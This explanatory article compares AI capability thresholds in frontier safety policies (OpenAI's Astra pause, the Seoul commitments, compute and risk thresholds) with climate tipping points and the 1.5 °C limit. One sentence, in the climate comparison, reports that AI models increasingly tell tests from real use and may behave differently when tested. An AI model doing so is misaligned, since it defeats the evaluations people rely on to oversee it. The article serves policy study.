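# Defining AI Capability Thresholds That Can Trigger Policy Action

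## What a capability threshold is and what it is for

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability, stated in advance, at which a developer has promised to act, for instance by adding protections or delaying a release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached "Critical", the top cybersecurity level in its safety policy. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

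Astra was a frontier AI model, meaning a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. OpenAI acted under its Preparedness Framework, which is a frontier safety policy. Such a policy, also called a framework, is a published document that describes how a developer tests for severe risks and responds to them. Most of these policies are built around if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated action if a stated condition is met.

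The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives a worked example. The "if" is a model that can coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The "then" has two parts. The developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such coaching. It may also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. Both restrictions are needed because anyone who holds the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse. A developer that cannot meet both should not deploy the model, or even store it, until it can.

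One reason to promise all this before any model has the ability is that people can agree to it even if they disagree about the future. Those who expect the ability within a year can agree because they expect safeguards to follow soon, while those who think it will never arrive expect to pay for little more than tests. An early promise also gives engineers a target. Security against a skilled thief takes a long time to build, and a company that expects a dangerous model in two years can work out when to start hiring.

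Karnofsky, who also wrote the Carnegie primer, argues in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) that an if-then commitment makes sense only where the safeguards are hard or costly. If they are quick and cheap, a developer should adopt them as soon as the risk looks plausible. He also considers scale, looking for threats with a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion.

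### From company policies to the Seoul commitments

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first one that September. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in 2024. According to Karnofsky, none of these early documents explained the method behind its thresholds. He did not fault the companies for this, since thorough research could have taken years and models would have kept advancing in the meantime.

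Governments then took up the idea. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, along with Zhipu.ai from China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Each signatory promised to publish a safety policy before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

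*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in AGORA, sets out voluntary commitments by AI companies. The companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, to explain how they chose those thresholds, and to monitor how close each model came to them. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risk below the threshold. Outsiders were to have some way to check compliance: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

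By December 2025, twelve companies had published frontier AI safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists capability thresholds in nine of them, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. The Seoul promise was about intolerable risk, but its text allowed companies to define the threshold by what a model can do instead, and most did.

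Companies can also revise their own thresholds. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4. Revision is reasonable in a young field, and the Seoul text provides for it, as long as companies publicly explain their reasons. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that some revisions had weakened commitments without clear justification. They point out that when a company keeps no log of changes, outsiders cannot easily tell an adaptation from a weakened commitment.

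### Compute, capability, risk and outcome

Before people use a model, nobody can measure the harm it will do. Every threshold therefore relies on a stand-in for harm, and four stand-ins are in use or under discussion.

The kind of threshold furthest from harm is a compute threshold, which is set at an amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Developers of general-purpose models above it must, among other duties, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute thresholds as a first filter because training compute correlates with ability, a developer can count it early, and outsiders can verify the count. But the correlation is loose. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation, so a fixed threshold will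 miss some dangerous small models and catch some harmless large ones. Heim and Koessler advise against using compute alone to decide which safeguards a model needs.

A capability threshold comes closer to measuring risk. OpenAI's "High" level for biology, for example, applies to a model that can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Testers can check for this ability before release, and the threshold applies to any model that has it, regardless of size. But a capability threshold leaves out factors outside the model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler et al., 2024) lists the number of people who want to do harm, their skill and access to the model, and how well society has prepared. It also notes that companies setting these thresholds have mostly considered whether an ability could lead to disaster, not how likely that is, which can make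 a threshold stricter than the risk warrants.

The term "capability threshold" has no settled definition. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) define it by a model's abilities together with adequate safeguards, and use "red line" for abilities that would be unacceptable whatever the safeguards. They acknowledge that others define it by abilities alone and treat safeguards as the response. This narrower definition is more practical because it separates what a model can do from whether its safeguards work.

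Aviation sets its thresholds in terms of risk, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm. The US Federal Aviation Administration holds that the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Risk thresholds directly address the harm people care about, and they let a regulator compare a cyberattack with an epidemic in the same units, such as expected deaths. But the risk from frontier models is hard to estimate. Aircraft makers have decades of data on how parts fail, whereas developers of frontier models have few past incidents and a product that people can use for almost anything. A company that must keep its estimated risk below a threshold also has a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should, for now, inform but not determine where capability thresholds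 are set.

Meta chose an outcome threshold. It starts from a list of catastrophic outcomes, works out scenarios that would lead to each, and asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" one of them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Meta belongs, commends this approach in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) because scenarios stay stable while models change. But once a rival has released a model with the same ability, a later model no longer "uniquely" enables the outcome, so it can fall below the threshold even though the danger remains. Stelling and colleagues similarly worry that standards could slip together at several companies that measure their risk relative to competitors.

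The choice of stand-in can determine whether a model triggers any action. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the cyberattack thresholds of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's "High" level depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether the model adds expected harm "at severe scale". The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's, even with both companies keeping their commitments.

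### Lines people choose and points where a system changes

The word "threshold" has two meanings. It can be a physical tipping point, such as the angle past which a leaning canoe rolls over instead of righting itself. It can also be a line people choose, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour. Nothing happens to a car as it passes that speed, but risk rises with speed and people needed to set a limit somewhere.

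Compute, capability, risk and outcome thresholds are all like speed limits in that people choose where to set them. A model does not suddenly change at its 10<sup>25</sup>th operation. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit* compares the problem to deciding how many hot days make a heatwave. Participants in the discussions it summarises, who came from AI companies, regulators and the nuclear and aviation industries, accepted that setting thresholds involves value judgements about how safe is safe enough, and that a precise-looking number can hide those judgements.

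People who mistake a chosen threshold for a point where danger rises sharply may feel safe just below it, where the danger is almost the same. If they make the opposite mistake, they may think they can negotiate over where a real jump in danger occurs. AI may have one candidate for such a jump, the point at which AI systems speed up AI research enough for progress to become self-reinforcing. Whether that point exists is an open question, and no company can settle it by defining a capability level.

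Climate science is a useful comparison because its researchers have had to deal with both tipping points and policy limits. Tipping points are critical values beyond which change in a system sustains itself, as when an ice sheet goes on shrinking without further warming. Governments have also agreed on policy limits of 1.5 and 2 °C, which they chose as a basis for action. Climate scientists have argued for two decades over what counts as a tipping point and whether anyone could predict one, and people working on AI policy now face many of the same problems.

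The comparison with climate science may still fail. Climate scientists have a long physical record, and many independent groups measure global temperature. But a model's ability has no natural unit, and the company that must obey the threshold usually runs the tests. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also notes that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which means they may behave differently when tested. The experts at the OECD discussions had similar doubts about borrowing from aviation and nuclear power, though some replied that nuclear power was itself new when its engineers began to discuss thresholds.

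### Four questions to ask of any threshold

Four questions make that check possible, for climate and AI alike. Two concern whether a threshold is measurable:

- Is the quantity specified?
- Can anyone measure it with known error?

Two concern whether it is actionable:

- Does warning come earlier than the time needed to respond?
- Is a named actor bound to a named action?

A quantity is specified if two competent readers of its definition would look for the same thing. Many company thresholds fail this test. Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve safety policies on 65 criteria adapted largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because the threshold depended on a word like "severe" with no measurable condition. The scores cover only the written policies. A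 company may be more careful in practice, but the written policy is what outsiders can hold it to.

Known error means that testers can state how far off a result may be, and in which direction. Tests of AI models can err in both directions. Results will be too low if testers put too little effort into elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability through tools, prompts and further training. They will be too high if the model has seen similar problems in training and memorised the answers. OpenAI's statement that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra is best read as a statement about error, meaning that the tests could no longer show that the model was below that level.

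A threshold can pass both tests of measurability and still be a poor guide to harm. The EU's compute threshold, for example, is about as well specified as a threshold can be, but the standard criticism is that it is only loosely related to actual danger. The four questions are therefore worth asking only about a quantity that there is already some reason to treat as a proxy for harm.

Even an accurate test can give its warning too late. Suppose a developer needs twelve months to build security that would keep out a well-funded thief, but its tests give the first warning only six months before a model reaches the dangerous level. The developer must then pause development for six months or risk the theft of a dangerous model. The usual remedy is a safety buffer, which sets the warning level below the level judged dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment primer recommends one because most tests are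 easier than the real task, so a model will pass them first. The right size for the buffer depends on how fast models improve, which is hard to predict.

Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for their most serious steps, including a pause in development, and that it is often unclear who has the final decision or a veto. This vagueness leaves room to respond sensibly to surprises, but it also means that a company can cross its own threshold and do very little without breaking a promise. Schuett and colleagues surveyed 166 experts in autumn 2024, and most agreed that a company should make a breach public and inform key stakeholders. They did not agree on what else the company should do.

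## How climate scientists define a tipping point

In everyday speech, a tipping point is the moment when a small extra push has a large effect. Two scientists using that definition could agree on every measurement of a shrinking ice sheet and still disagree about whether it had tipped. Lenton, Held and colleagues proposed a stricter definition in *Tipping elements in the Earth's climate system* (PNAS, 2008). Later researchers have mostly built on that definition or disputed it.

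### The formal definition

Lenton and colleagues use the term "tipping element" for a part of the Earth system that can tip, such as an ice sheet, a rainforest or an ocean current. It must be at least roughly 1,000 kilometres across. Anyone who claims that it has a tipping point has to specify five things:

- a control variable, ρ, which combines the pressures on the system into one number (usually global warming)
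- the critical value of that variable, ρ<sub>crit</sub>
- a feature of the system, F, such as the volume of ice on Greenland
- the size of change in that feature, ΔF, that counts as a change in kind
- an observation time, T, after which someone checks for the change

The system has a tipping point if a small increase δρ beyond the critical value, kept up for long enough, makes the feature differ by at least ΔF at time T:

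|F(ρ<sub>crit</sub> + δρ, T) − F(ρ<sub>crit</sub>, T)| ≥ ΔF

*Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues, 2022) applies this definition to warming. It sets the small increase at about 0.2 °C, which is within the natural variability of global temperature. The resulting change must be significantly larger than the system's own natural variation.

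Whether a system appears to have tipped can depend on when it is observed. If warming passed Greenland's critical value today and stayed above it, an observer who took accurate measurements after 50 years would find a slightly smaller ice sheet and might conclude that nothing had tipped. Equally accurate measurements after 10,000 years would show that most of the ice was gone.

The inequality does not require the change to be fast, permanent or driven by feedback. Lenton and colleagues added conditions that make a tipping element relevant to policy. Decisions made within a "political time horizon" of about a century must be able to determine whether the system reaches its critical value. The change must also become visible within an "ethical time horizon" of about 1,000 years. A significant number of people must also care about the system, because the wider climate or human welfare depends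 on it, or because it is unique.

These conditions are value judgements, and they affect which systems are included. Armstrong McKay and colleagues extended the ethical time horizon to about 10,000 years, long enough to include the slow collapse of ice sheets. Physics determines the temperature at which an ice sheet begins an unstoppable retreat, but whether governments should worry about a retreat that lasts 5,000 years depends on what people owe to distant generations.

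### A simple model of tipping

One short equation shows how a gradual push can produce a sudden change:

dx/dt = m + x − x³

Here x is the state of the system, m is the control variable, and dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. The term x is a positive feedback, because the further x moves from zero, the harder this term pushes it in the same direction. The term −x³ pushes x back toward zero and outweighs the feedback when x is far from zero.

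When m is zero, the system can rest at −1 or at 1. It can also balance at 0, but the slightest push sends it to one side. Suppose the system starts at −1 and m slowly rises. By m = 0.3, the lower resting state has risen only to about −0.79, while the unstable balance point has moved down to about −0.34. At m ≈ 0.385, the two meet near −0.58 and vanish. The only remaining resting state is near 1.15, so x moves all the way there.

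The system is at rest when m = x³ − x. The lower resting state disappears at the point where small displacements stop shrinking, which happens when 1 − 3x² = 0, or x = −1/√3. Putting that value into the first equation gives the critical value, m = 2/(3√3), or about 0.385. In the formal definition, m is the control variable, 0.385 is its critical value, x is the feature, and about 1.7 is the size of the change.

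The feedback creates the threshold. If we reverse the sign of the x term so that it resists change, the system has exactly one resting state for every value of m, and x rises smoothly as m increases.

A unit of time in the model could stand for a day or a century, so the equation does not determine whether the change is abrupt in human terms. It does show that the change is faster the further m goes past the critical value. If m stays at 0.40, x takes about 19 units of time to move from −1 to 1. At 0.50, it takes about six. Ice sheets behave similarly. Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimate that Greenland's ice would take about 10,000 years to melt, but as little as 1,000 if warming went far beyond the threshold.

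Because the change starts slowly, it can also be reversed early on. If m falls below 0.385 again before x passes the unstable balance point, x returns to the lower state. For the same reason, Armstrong McKay and colleagues think the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets might survive a period above their thresholds, probably lasting decades, if temperatures then fell.

Once x has reached the upper state, it stays near 1 even if m returns to zero, where x began at −1. The upper state vanishes only when m falls to about −0.385, and x then drops back. Scientists call this dependence on history hysteresis. The Greenland ice sheet appears to have it too. Armstrong McKay and colleagues put the threshold for its collapse at about 1.5 °C of warming, but evidence from models and past climates suggests that the ice grows to full coverage only below about 0.3 to 0.5 °C.

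### From a definition to a table of temperatures

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses a much shorter definition. In the IPCC's *Glossary* for its Sixth Assessment Report, a tipping point is "a critical threshold beyond which a system reorganises, often abruptly and/or irreversibly". The word "often" means the change need not be abrupt or irreversible, so the definition requires only that the system reorganises. Armstrong McKay and colleagues complain that the report never gave criteria for reorganisation. The report named up to 15 candidate tipping elements without explicitly stating their temperature thresholds, and it listed irreversible ocean warming alongside them, which has no clear critical threshold.

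"Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points" defines a tipping point as a change in part of the climate system that becomes self-perpetuating beyond a warming threshold and leads to substantial and widespread impacts. The researchers searched studies published since 2008 for proposed tipping elements. For each one, they gathered evidence on feedback, temperature, reversibility, speed and impacts, then used their judgement to set a lower, a central and an upper estimate of the threshold. They also rated their confidence in each estimate. The final list has sixteen tipping elements. Nine are "global core" elements, which affect how the whole Earth system works, and seven are "regional impact" elements, which matter mainly to human welfare or as unique features of the Earth.

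Three entries from their table show how much the estimates vary:

| System | Warming threshold: central (lower to upper) | Confidence in threshold | Time for the change | Confidence in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5 °C (0.8 to 3.0) | High | 10,000 years (1,000 to 15,000) | Medium |
| Low-latitude coral reefs | 1.5 °C (1.0 to 2.0) | High | About 10 years | Medium |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4.0 °C (1.4 to 8.0) | Low | 50 years (15 to 300) | Medium |

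Armstrong McKay and colleagues call a crossing "possible" once warming passes the lower estimate and "likely" once it passes the central one. At the time of their study, the world had warmed by about 1.1 °C, enough to put five tipping elements in the "possible" range. When OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, it was roughly claiming that a crossing was possible in this sense.

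The Greenland estimate is based on several models that give different results. Three studies put the critical warming at about 1.5, 1.6 and 2.7 °C. A fourth, which simulated the ice and the atmosphere together, found no threshold for collapse, so the IPCC reported limited evidence of irreversible loss below 3 °C. But in the fourth study's simulations, some of the ice never returned once the loss exceeded the equivalent of 3.5 metres of sea level, which corresponds to warming of roughly 2 to 2.5 °C. Armstrong McKay and colleagues took this partial loss as a sign of self-perpetuating change, even without a total collapse. The disagreement is therefore partly about which result counts as tipping.

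The evidence is weaker for the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC), the system of currents that carries warm surface water north and cold deep water south. It collapsed in three runs of one climate model at 1.4 to 1.9 °C of warming and in two runs of another at 2.2 to 2.5 °C. Other models showed only a gradual decline, but the IPCC judged that such models tend to make the AMOC unrealistically stable, and they also leave out meltwater from Greenland. The resulting range, 1.4 to 8 °C, is too wide to help much in judging whether a given amount of warming is safe.

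A tipping point may not have a single threshold temperature. *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues, 2025) points out that in some models the AMOC collapses in one run and survives in another under identical emissions. The simple model suggests that this happens because natural variability can tip a system before the control variable reaches its critical value, and that tipping becomes more likely as the variable approaches that value. When m is zero, only a random push larger than 1 can carry x from the lower state past the balance point, but at m = 0.3 a push of about 0.45 is enough.

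### Must the change be fast, permanent or self-sustaining?

Some researchers count a change as tipping only if it is abrupt. That rule excludes ice sheets, which take centuries or millennia to collapse. Armstrong McKay and colleagues require only that the system's own dynamics set the pace of change once the threshold is crossed. The IPCC's glossary has two definitions of abruptness. An "abrupt change" is much faster than the typical rate in the system's history, while an "abrupt climate change" takes a few decades or less, so an ice sheet's collapse could meet the first definition but not the second. Speed is the wrong test for many decisions, since a city planning its sea walls, for example, also needs to know whether the sea will keep rising after warming stops.

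The IPCC's 2019 special report on the oceans and ice required that a system not return to its initial state after a tipping point, even if the pressures on it eased. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment dropped that requirement because it is hard to prove with models that a change is irreversible over very long periods. Global Tipping Points' *Key concepts* (2023), published with the first of two large reports on the subject, explicitly allows for tipping points that are reversible or not abrupt.

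Self-sustaining change is the most useful of the three tests because it separates a true threshold from a strong but proportionate response. Arctic summer sea ice shows the difference. Its place on the 2008 list seemed justified because bright ice reflects sunlight and dark water absorbs it, so melting causes warming, which causes more melting.

A positive feedback can amplify a loss without making it self-sustaining. Suppose each unit of melting causes another half unit. The total is 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which adds up to 2, so the feedback doubles the loss and then stops. The loss continues without further warming only if each unit causes at least one more. Arctic summer ice seems to be below that threshold. Its decline has closely followed cumulative emissions, partly because open water loses more heat, which dampens the feedback. Models project that Septembers will be ice-free occasionally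 above 1.5 °C of warming, often above 2 °C and every year at about 3 °C, with no point after which the remaining ice would disappear without further warming.

Armstrong McKay and colleagues therefore moved summer sea ice into a separate category, "threshold-free feedback". The loss of this ice is no less serious, but it has no threshold to stay below, so any warming avoided would save some ice. Arctic winter sea ice stayed on their list of tipping elements because it collapses abruptly in some models beyond about 4.5 °C.

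### How large a tipping point must be

A single pond in thawing permafrost can pass a point of no return, but it is too small to count as a climate tipping point. If thousands of small systems tip at widely different temperatures, their total effect rises smoothly with warming, without a common threshold. Armstrong McKay and colleagues treat methane trapped in the seabed as another threshold-free feedback. If many small systems tip at nearly the same temperature across a region about 1,000 kilometres wide, they can count together as one tipping element.

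Some permafrost processes have a tipping threshold and others don't. The authors treat gradual thaw as threshold-free. They classify abrupt thaw, in which slopes slump and new lakes form, as a regional tipping element with a central estimate of 1.5 °C. They classify large-scale collapse, driven partly by heat from decomposition within the soil, as a global tipping element at 4 °C, with low confidence. Whether permafrost has tipped therefore depends on which process is meant.

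Warm-water coral reefs are a harder case. When the water gets too hot, corals expel the algae that feed them and turn white. This is called bleaching, and bleached corals often die. Bleaching happens reef by reef, but a marine heatwave can bleach corals along the whole Great Barrier Reef at once, so Armstrong McKay and colleagues count reefs as a regional tipping element.

On 13 October 2025, the second Global Tipping Points Report, by 160 scientists from 23 countries, concluded that these reefs were passing their tipping point. The University of Southampton's *New reality as world reaches first climate tipping point* (2025) called this the first of many tipping points in the Earth system, although Armstrong McKay and colleagues had written in 2022 that parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet might have passed theirs. In *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A*, McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta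 (2025) explained the conclusion about reefs. They put the threshold between 1 and 1.5 °C of warming, with a central estimate of 1.2 °C. Warming had reached about 1.35 °C, and warming in 2024 had exceeded 1.5 °C. Between 2023 and 2025, more than 80% of the world's warm-water reefs had experienced enough heat to cause bleaching.

The conclusion depends heavily on which estimate one uses. In the 2022 table, the central threshold for reefs was 1.5 °C and the upper one 2 °C. At 1.35 °C of warming, a crossing was therefore "possible" under the 2022 estimates and "likely" under the 2025 ones. McField and colleagues acknowledge that the first report, in 2023, did not announce a crossing even though warming had already passed 1.2 °C. They explain that they had not expected to be so close to the upper estimate so soon, and that the bleaching since then had added evidence. Even with a published threshold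 and good temperature measurements, scientists still had to judge when the evidence justified the claim.

Other scientists disputed it, as the Guardian's *Planet's 1st Climate Tipping Point Reached, report says* noted. Peter Mumby of the University of Queensland accepted that reefs were in decline but argued that corals could adapt and that some reefs might remain viable even at 2 °C. This disagreement is about biology, and better data on heat-tolerant corals could help resolve it. The IPCC is less hopeful and projects that 70 to 90% of reefs will be lost at 1.5 °C and nearly all of them by 2 °C.

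The wording was also disputed. Science Media Centre Spain's *Warm-water coral reefs pass their point of no return* (2025) presented the finding as final in its headline. McField and colleagues wrote "It's a process", and argued that reefs could still function at a meaningful scale if warming stabilised below 1.2 °C after a small overshoot. In the same article, the climate scientist Pep Canadell set aside "the controversy over what is and is not a tipping point" and pointed to the damage, which was growing every year.

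### How the field works with disagreement

Climate scientists use a shared glossary, among other tools, and revise it in public instead of waiting for a perfect definition. In November 2025, the IPCC and the World Climate Research Programme, which coordinates international climate research, held a workshop in Paris to prepare for the IPCC's next assessment, the first with a chapter devoted to tipping points and related events. *Earth system high-impact events, tipping points and their consequences* (Hansen, van der Wel and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants found the existing definition of a tipping point "too vague and confusing". They also thought the word "point" was misleading, because some systems have several thresholds.

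The participants proposed defining the system instead. A tipping element, or tipping system, would be a part of the Earth system in which crossing a critical threshold sets off "self-reinforcing changes" that are abrupt, irreversible on human timescales, or both. Unlike the old wording, this definition requires feedback, so a summer sea-ice decline that merely follows emissions would not qualify. The participants could not agree on whether to use "element" or "system", and they noted that "irreversible" and "human timescales" still needed definitions. The wording is a recommendation that the IPCC's authors may change or ignore.

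Where evidence is thin, researchers can turn to expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for probabilities. For *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system* (2009), Kriegler, Hall and colleagues asked 43 scientists about major changes in five systems, including the AMOC and the Greenland ice sheet. Each expert could give a range of probabilities, so that someone who knew little could give a wide one. From these answers, the researchers calculated a cautious minimum for the chance of triggering at least one of the five changes, which was 16% for warming of 2 to 4 °C above the level of 2000 and 56% for more than 4 °C. Armstrong McKay and colleagues, whose own table relies on the judgement of its ten authors, wrote in 2022 that a new elicitation was overdue.

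The IPCC also gives ordinary words fixed meanings. It rates its confidence in a finding from very low to very high, depending on the quality of the evidence and how well it agrees. A separate scale covers probability, where "likely" means at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. These scales help readers notice when a judgement changes. Armstrong McKay and colleagues report that the IPCC called an AMOC collapse this century "very unlikely" in 2019 and "unlikely", with medium confidence, in the Sixth Assessment, which raised the highest probability consistent with its wording from 10% to 33%.

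The system works only if everyone uses the words in the same way. When Armstrong McKay and colleagues call a crossing "likely", they mean that warming has passed their central estimate, which is closer to even odds than to 66%. The IPCC's own glossary used "low-likelihood, high-impact outcome" both for events with a low probability and for events whose probability is not well known. The Paris participants worried that readers would assume the IPCC had assessed the probability and found it to be low, so they suggested "high impact potential" events instead.

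## Temperature limits and whether they make governments act

Governments negotiated the limits of 1.5 and 2 °C, whereas scientists estimate where an ice sheet or an ocean current will tip. In the United Nations climate convention of 1992, governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, without naming a temperature. The Copenhagen Accord of 2009 named 2 °C and attributed it to "the scientific view". Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, point out that no such view existed, since scientists agreed that dangerous thresholds exist but not on where they are. Within a year, negotiators were discussing 1.5 °C, and under the Paris Agreement of 2015 countries aim to keep warming well below 2 °C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C.

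Fear of tipping points arguably helped bring about these limits, but according to Kopp and colleagues, the choice rested largely on evidence of economic harm and concern for vulnerable people. Several central estimates in the 2022 table of tipping points are at 1.5 °C, but their ranges extend well above and below it.

### Measuring 1.5 °C

Even a numerical limit is ambiguous until people agree how to measure it. The Paris Agreement refers to "pre-industrial levels" without giving dates. Scientists use the average from 1850 to 1900 as the baseline for temperature, while the World Meteorological Organization, the UN's weather and climate agency, compares carbon dioxide with its level in 1750. A different temperature baseline would raise or lower every warming figure by the same amount.

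The averaging period matters even more. The WMO's annual estimates were 1.46 °C above the baseline in 2023, 1.55 °C in 2024 and 1.43 °C in 2025, each ±0.13 °C, as the Korean journalist 정 (2026) reported in *'전례 없는' '극단' '최악' '가중'…기후변화 대응 의지 있나*. The first nine months of 2026 averaged about 1.47 °C, according to WMO's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026). In November, the EU's Copernicus climate service put the chance that 2026 as a whole would exceed 1.5 °C at more than 99%, as the Chinese journalist 潘 (2026) reported in *1.5摄氏度升温阈值99%被突破，厄尔尼诺还将推高全球气温*. One reason is the current El Niño, a natural, recurring release of heat stored in the Pacific Ocean, which may add 0.1 to 0.2 °C.

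Scientists judge whether warming has passed the 1.5 °C limit by an average over about 20 years, because single years fluctuate. If one calendar year were enough, the world would have breached the limit in 2024, returned below it in 2025 and breached it again in 2026, even though the underlying warming never stopped rising. A temporary rise above 1.5 °C does not breach the Paris Agreement, as Chronicle India's *WMO Warns of Record Global Temperatures Through 2030* explains.

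Averaging warming over 20 years prevents false alarms, but it also delays confirmation that a limit has been crossed. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) estimates that human activity is warming the world by 0.27 °C per decade. The average of the past 20 years runs about ten years behind the present, so at that rate it would not reach 1.5 °C until actual warming was almost 1.8 °C.

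*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster et al., Earth System Science Data, 2026) avoids most of this delay by estimating how much of a given year's warming people caused, which removes El Niño and other natural influences. Using the methods of the IPCC's latest assessment, it puts human-induced warming at 1.37 °C in 2025. Observed warming averaged 1.26 °C from 2016 to 2025. The journal's summary of the study projects that human-induced warming will pass 1.5 °C in about four years.

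### The case against tipping points as a call to action

Climate researchers began talking publicly about tipping points partly to create urgency. James Hansen did so in a 2005 lecture, before the term had a formal definition. Kopp and colleagues, a group of natural and social scientists, argue that the term does not create useful urgency and that scientists should rely on it less.

Researchers have applied the term "tipping point" to ocean currents and the Amazon, but also to social cohesion, clean energy prices and food waste. Even within climate science, a government cannot tell from the label alone how fast a change would come or whether anyone could reverse it, as ice sheets and Arctic summer sea ice show.

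Kopp and colleagues then argue that uncertainty makes tipping points a poor trigger for policy. Nobody knows exactly how much warming would set off any of them. If scientists knew that the ice sheets and coral reefs would collapse at exactly 1.50 °C, governments might have reason to hold warming at 1.49 °C by almost any means, even by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. A working trigger would also require each government or agency to specify what it would do if, and only if, it knew that a tipping point was close. Some coastal planners already allow for a rapid collapse of ice sheets. For most other tipping points, the only options are faster emission cuts, which are desirable anyway, and emergency attempts to cool the planet or hold back the ice.

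People tend to act on threats that seem certain and close, and governments often change policy after a visible disaster. Kopp told Grist, an online magazine, that New York City put money into climate adaptation after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, whereas nobody will ever be able to name the day the West Antarctic ice sheet collapses.

There is little direct evidence on motivation. A survey in Britain found that people knew less about tipping points than about climate change in general, and had more doubt that society could respond to them. In an experiment, participants who read about tipping points did not differ significantly from those who read about steady climate change in how controllable they thought climate change was. This result counts somewhat against the idea that tipping points motivate people, but it doesn't support the fear that they cause despair either. Kopp and colleagues present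 that fear as a hypothesis for others to test.

Finally, Kopp and colleagues object that people confuse tipping points with the negotiated temperature limits. Interviews and surveys in 2017 found that this confusion was common among participants in the international climate negotiations, and the phrase "the 1.5 °C tipping point" appears in both news reports and scientific studies. Someone who believes 1.5 °C is a tipping point might support dangerous emergency measures to defend an arbitrary number, or give up once warming passes it. Scientists could also lose credibility if the world passes 1.5 °C, which current projections put around 2030, and no obvious catastrophe follows. Kopp and colleagues would keep the temperature limits but describe them as benchmarks for limiting harm that grows with every fraction of a degree.

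### Replies from researchers who keep the concept

Tim Lenton, who led the 2008 work on the formal definition of tipping points, told Grist that the critique misrepresented his and his colleagues' efforts to make the term clear. He worried that readers would think tipping points did not exist. In his experience, the idea helps people understand the risks. Kopp does not deny that ice sheets or currents could collapse. He and Lenton disagree mainly about how to talk about those risks, and neither has much data on that question.

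Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *To tip or not to tip*, accept that "tipping" has become an ambiguous term. They compare it to catastrophe theory, a mathematical account of sudden change that fell out of favour after researchers in the 1970s applied it too loosely. But they would repair the concept instead of dropping it. They say a system tips if it stops responding roughly in proportion to the pressure on it, a self-amplifying feedback explains the change, and the system then stays in a new regime for at least as long as the transition took.

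Researchers can test this definition on data, which largely answers the complaint about vagueness. But it does not help a government that wants a trigger. If the Atlantic overturning circulation took 50 years to collapse, nobody could confirm the collapse under this definition until another 50 years had passed.

An expert on social tipping points, interviewed in e-mc2.gr's *'A cascade can be more positive'*, offers a more practical defence, arguing that people who understand a tipping risk can make themselves less vulnerable to it, even if they cannot prevent it. Kopp and colleagues want much the same preparation for any outcome that could be severe, whether or not it fits a definition of tipping.

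### A game with a threshold

The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied how uncertainty affects cooperation by having people play games for money. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) found that players cooperated just as well when they did not know how large a catastrophe would be, but that cooperation collapsed when they did not know what threshold would trigger it. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014) varied the uncertainty about the threshold in steps to find the level at which cooperation fails.

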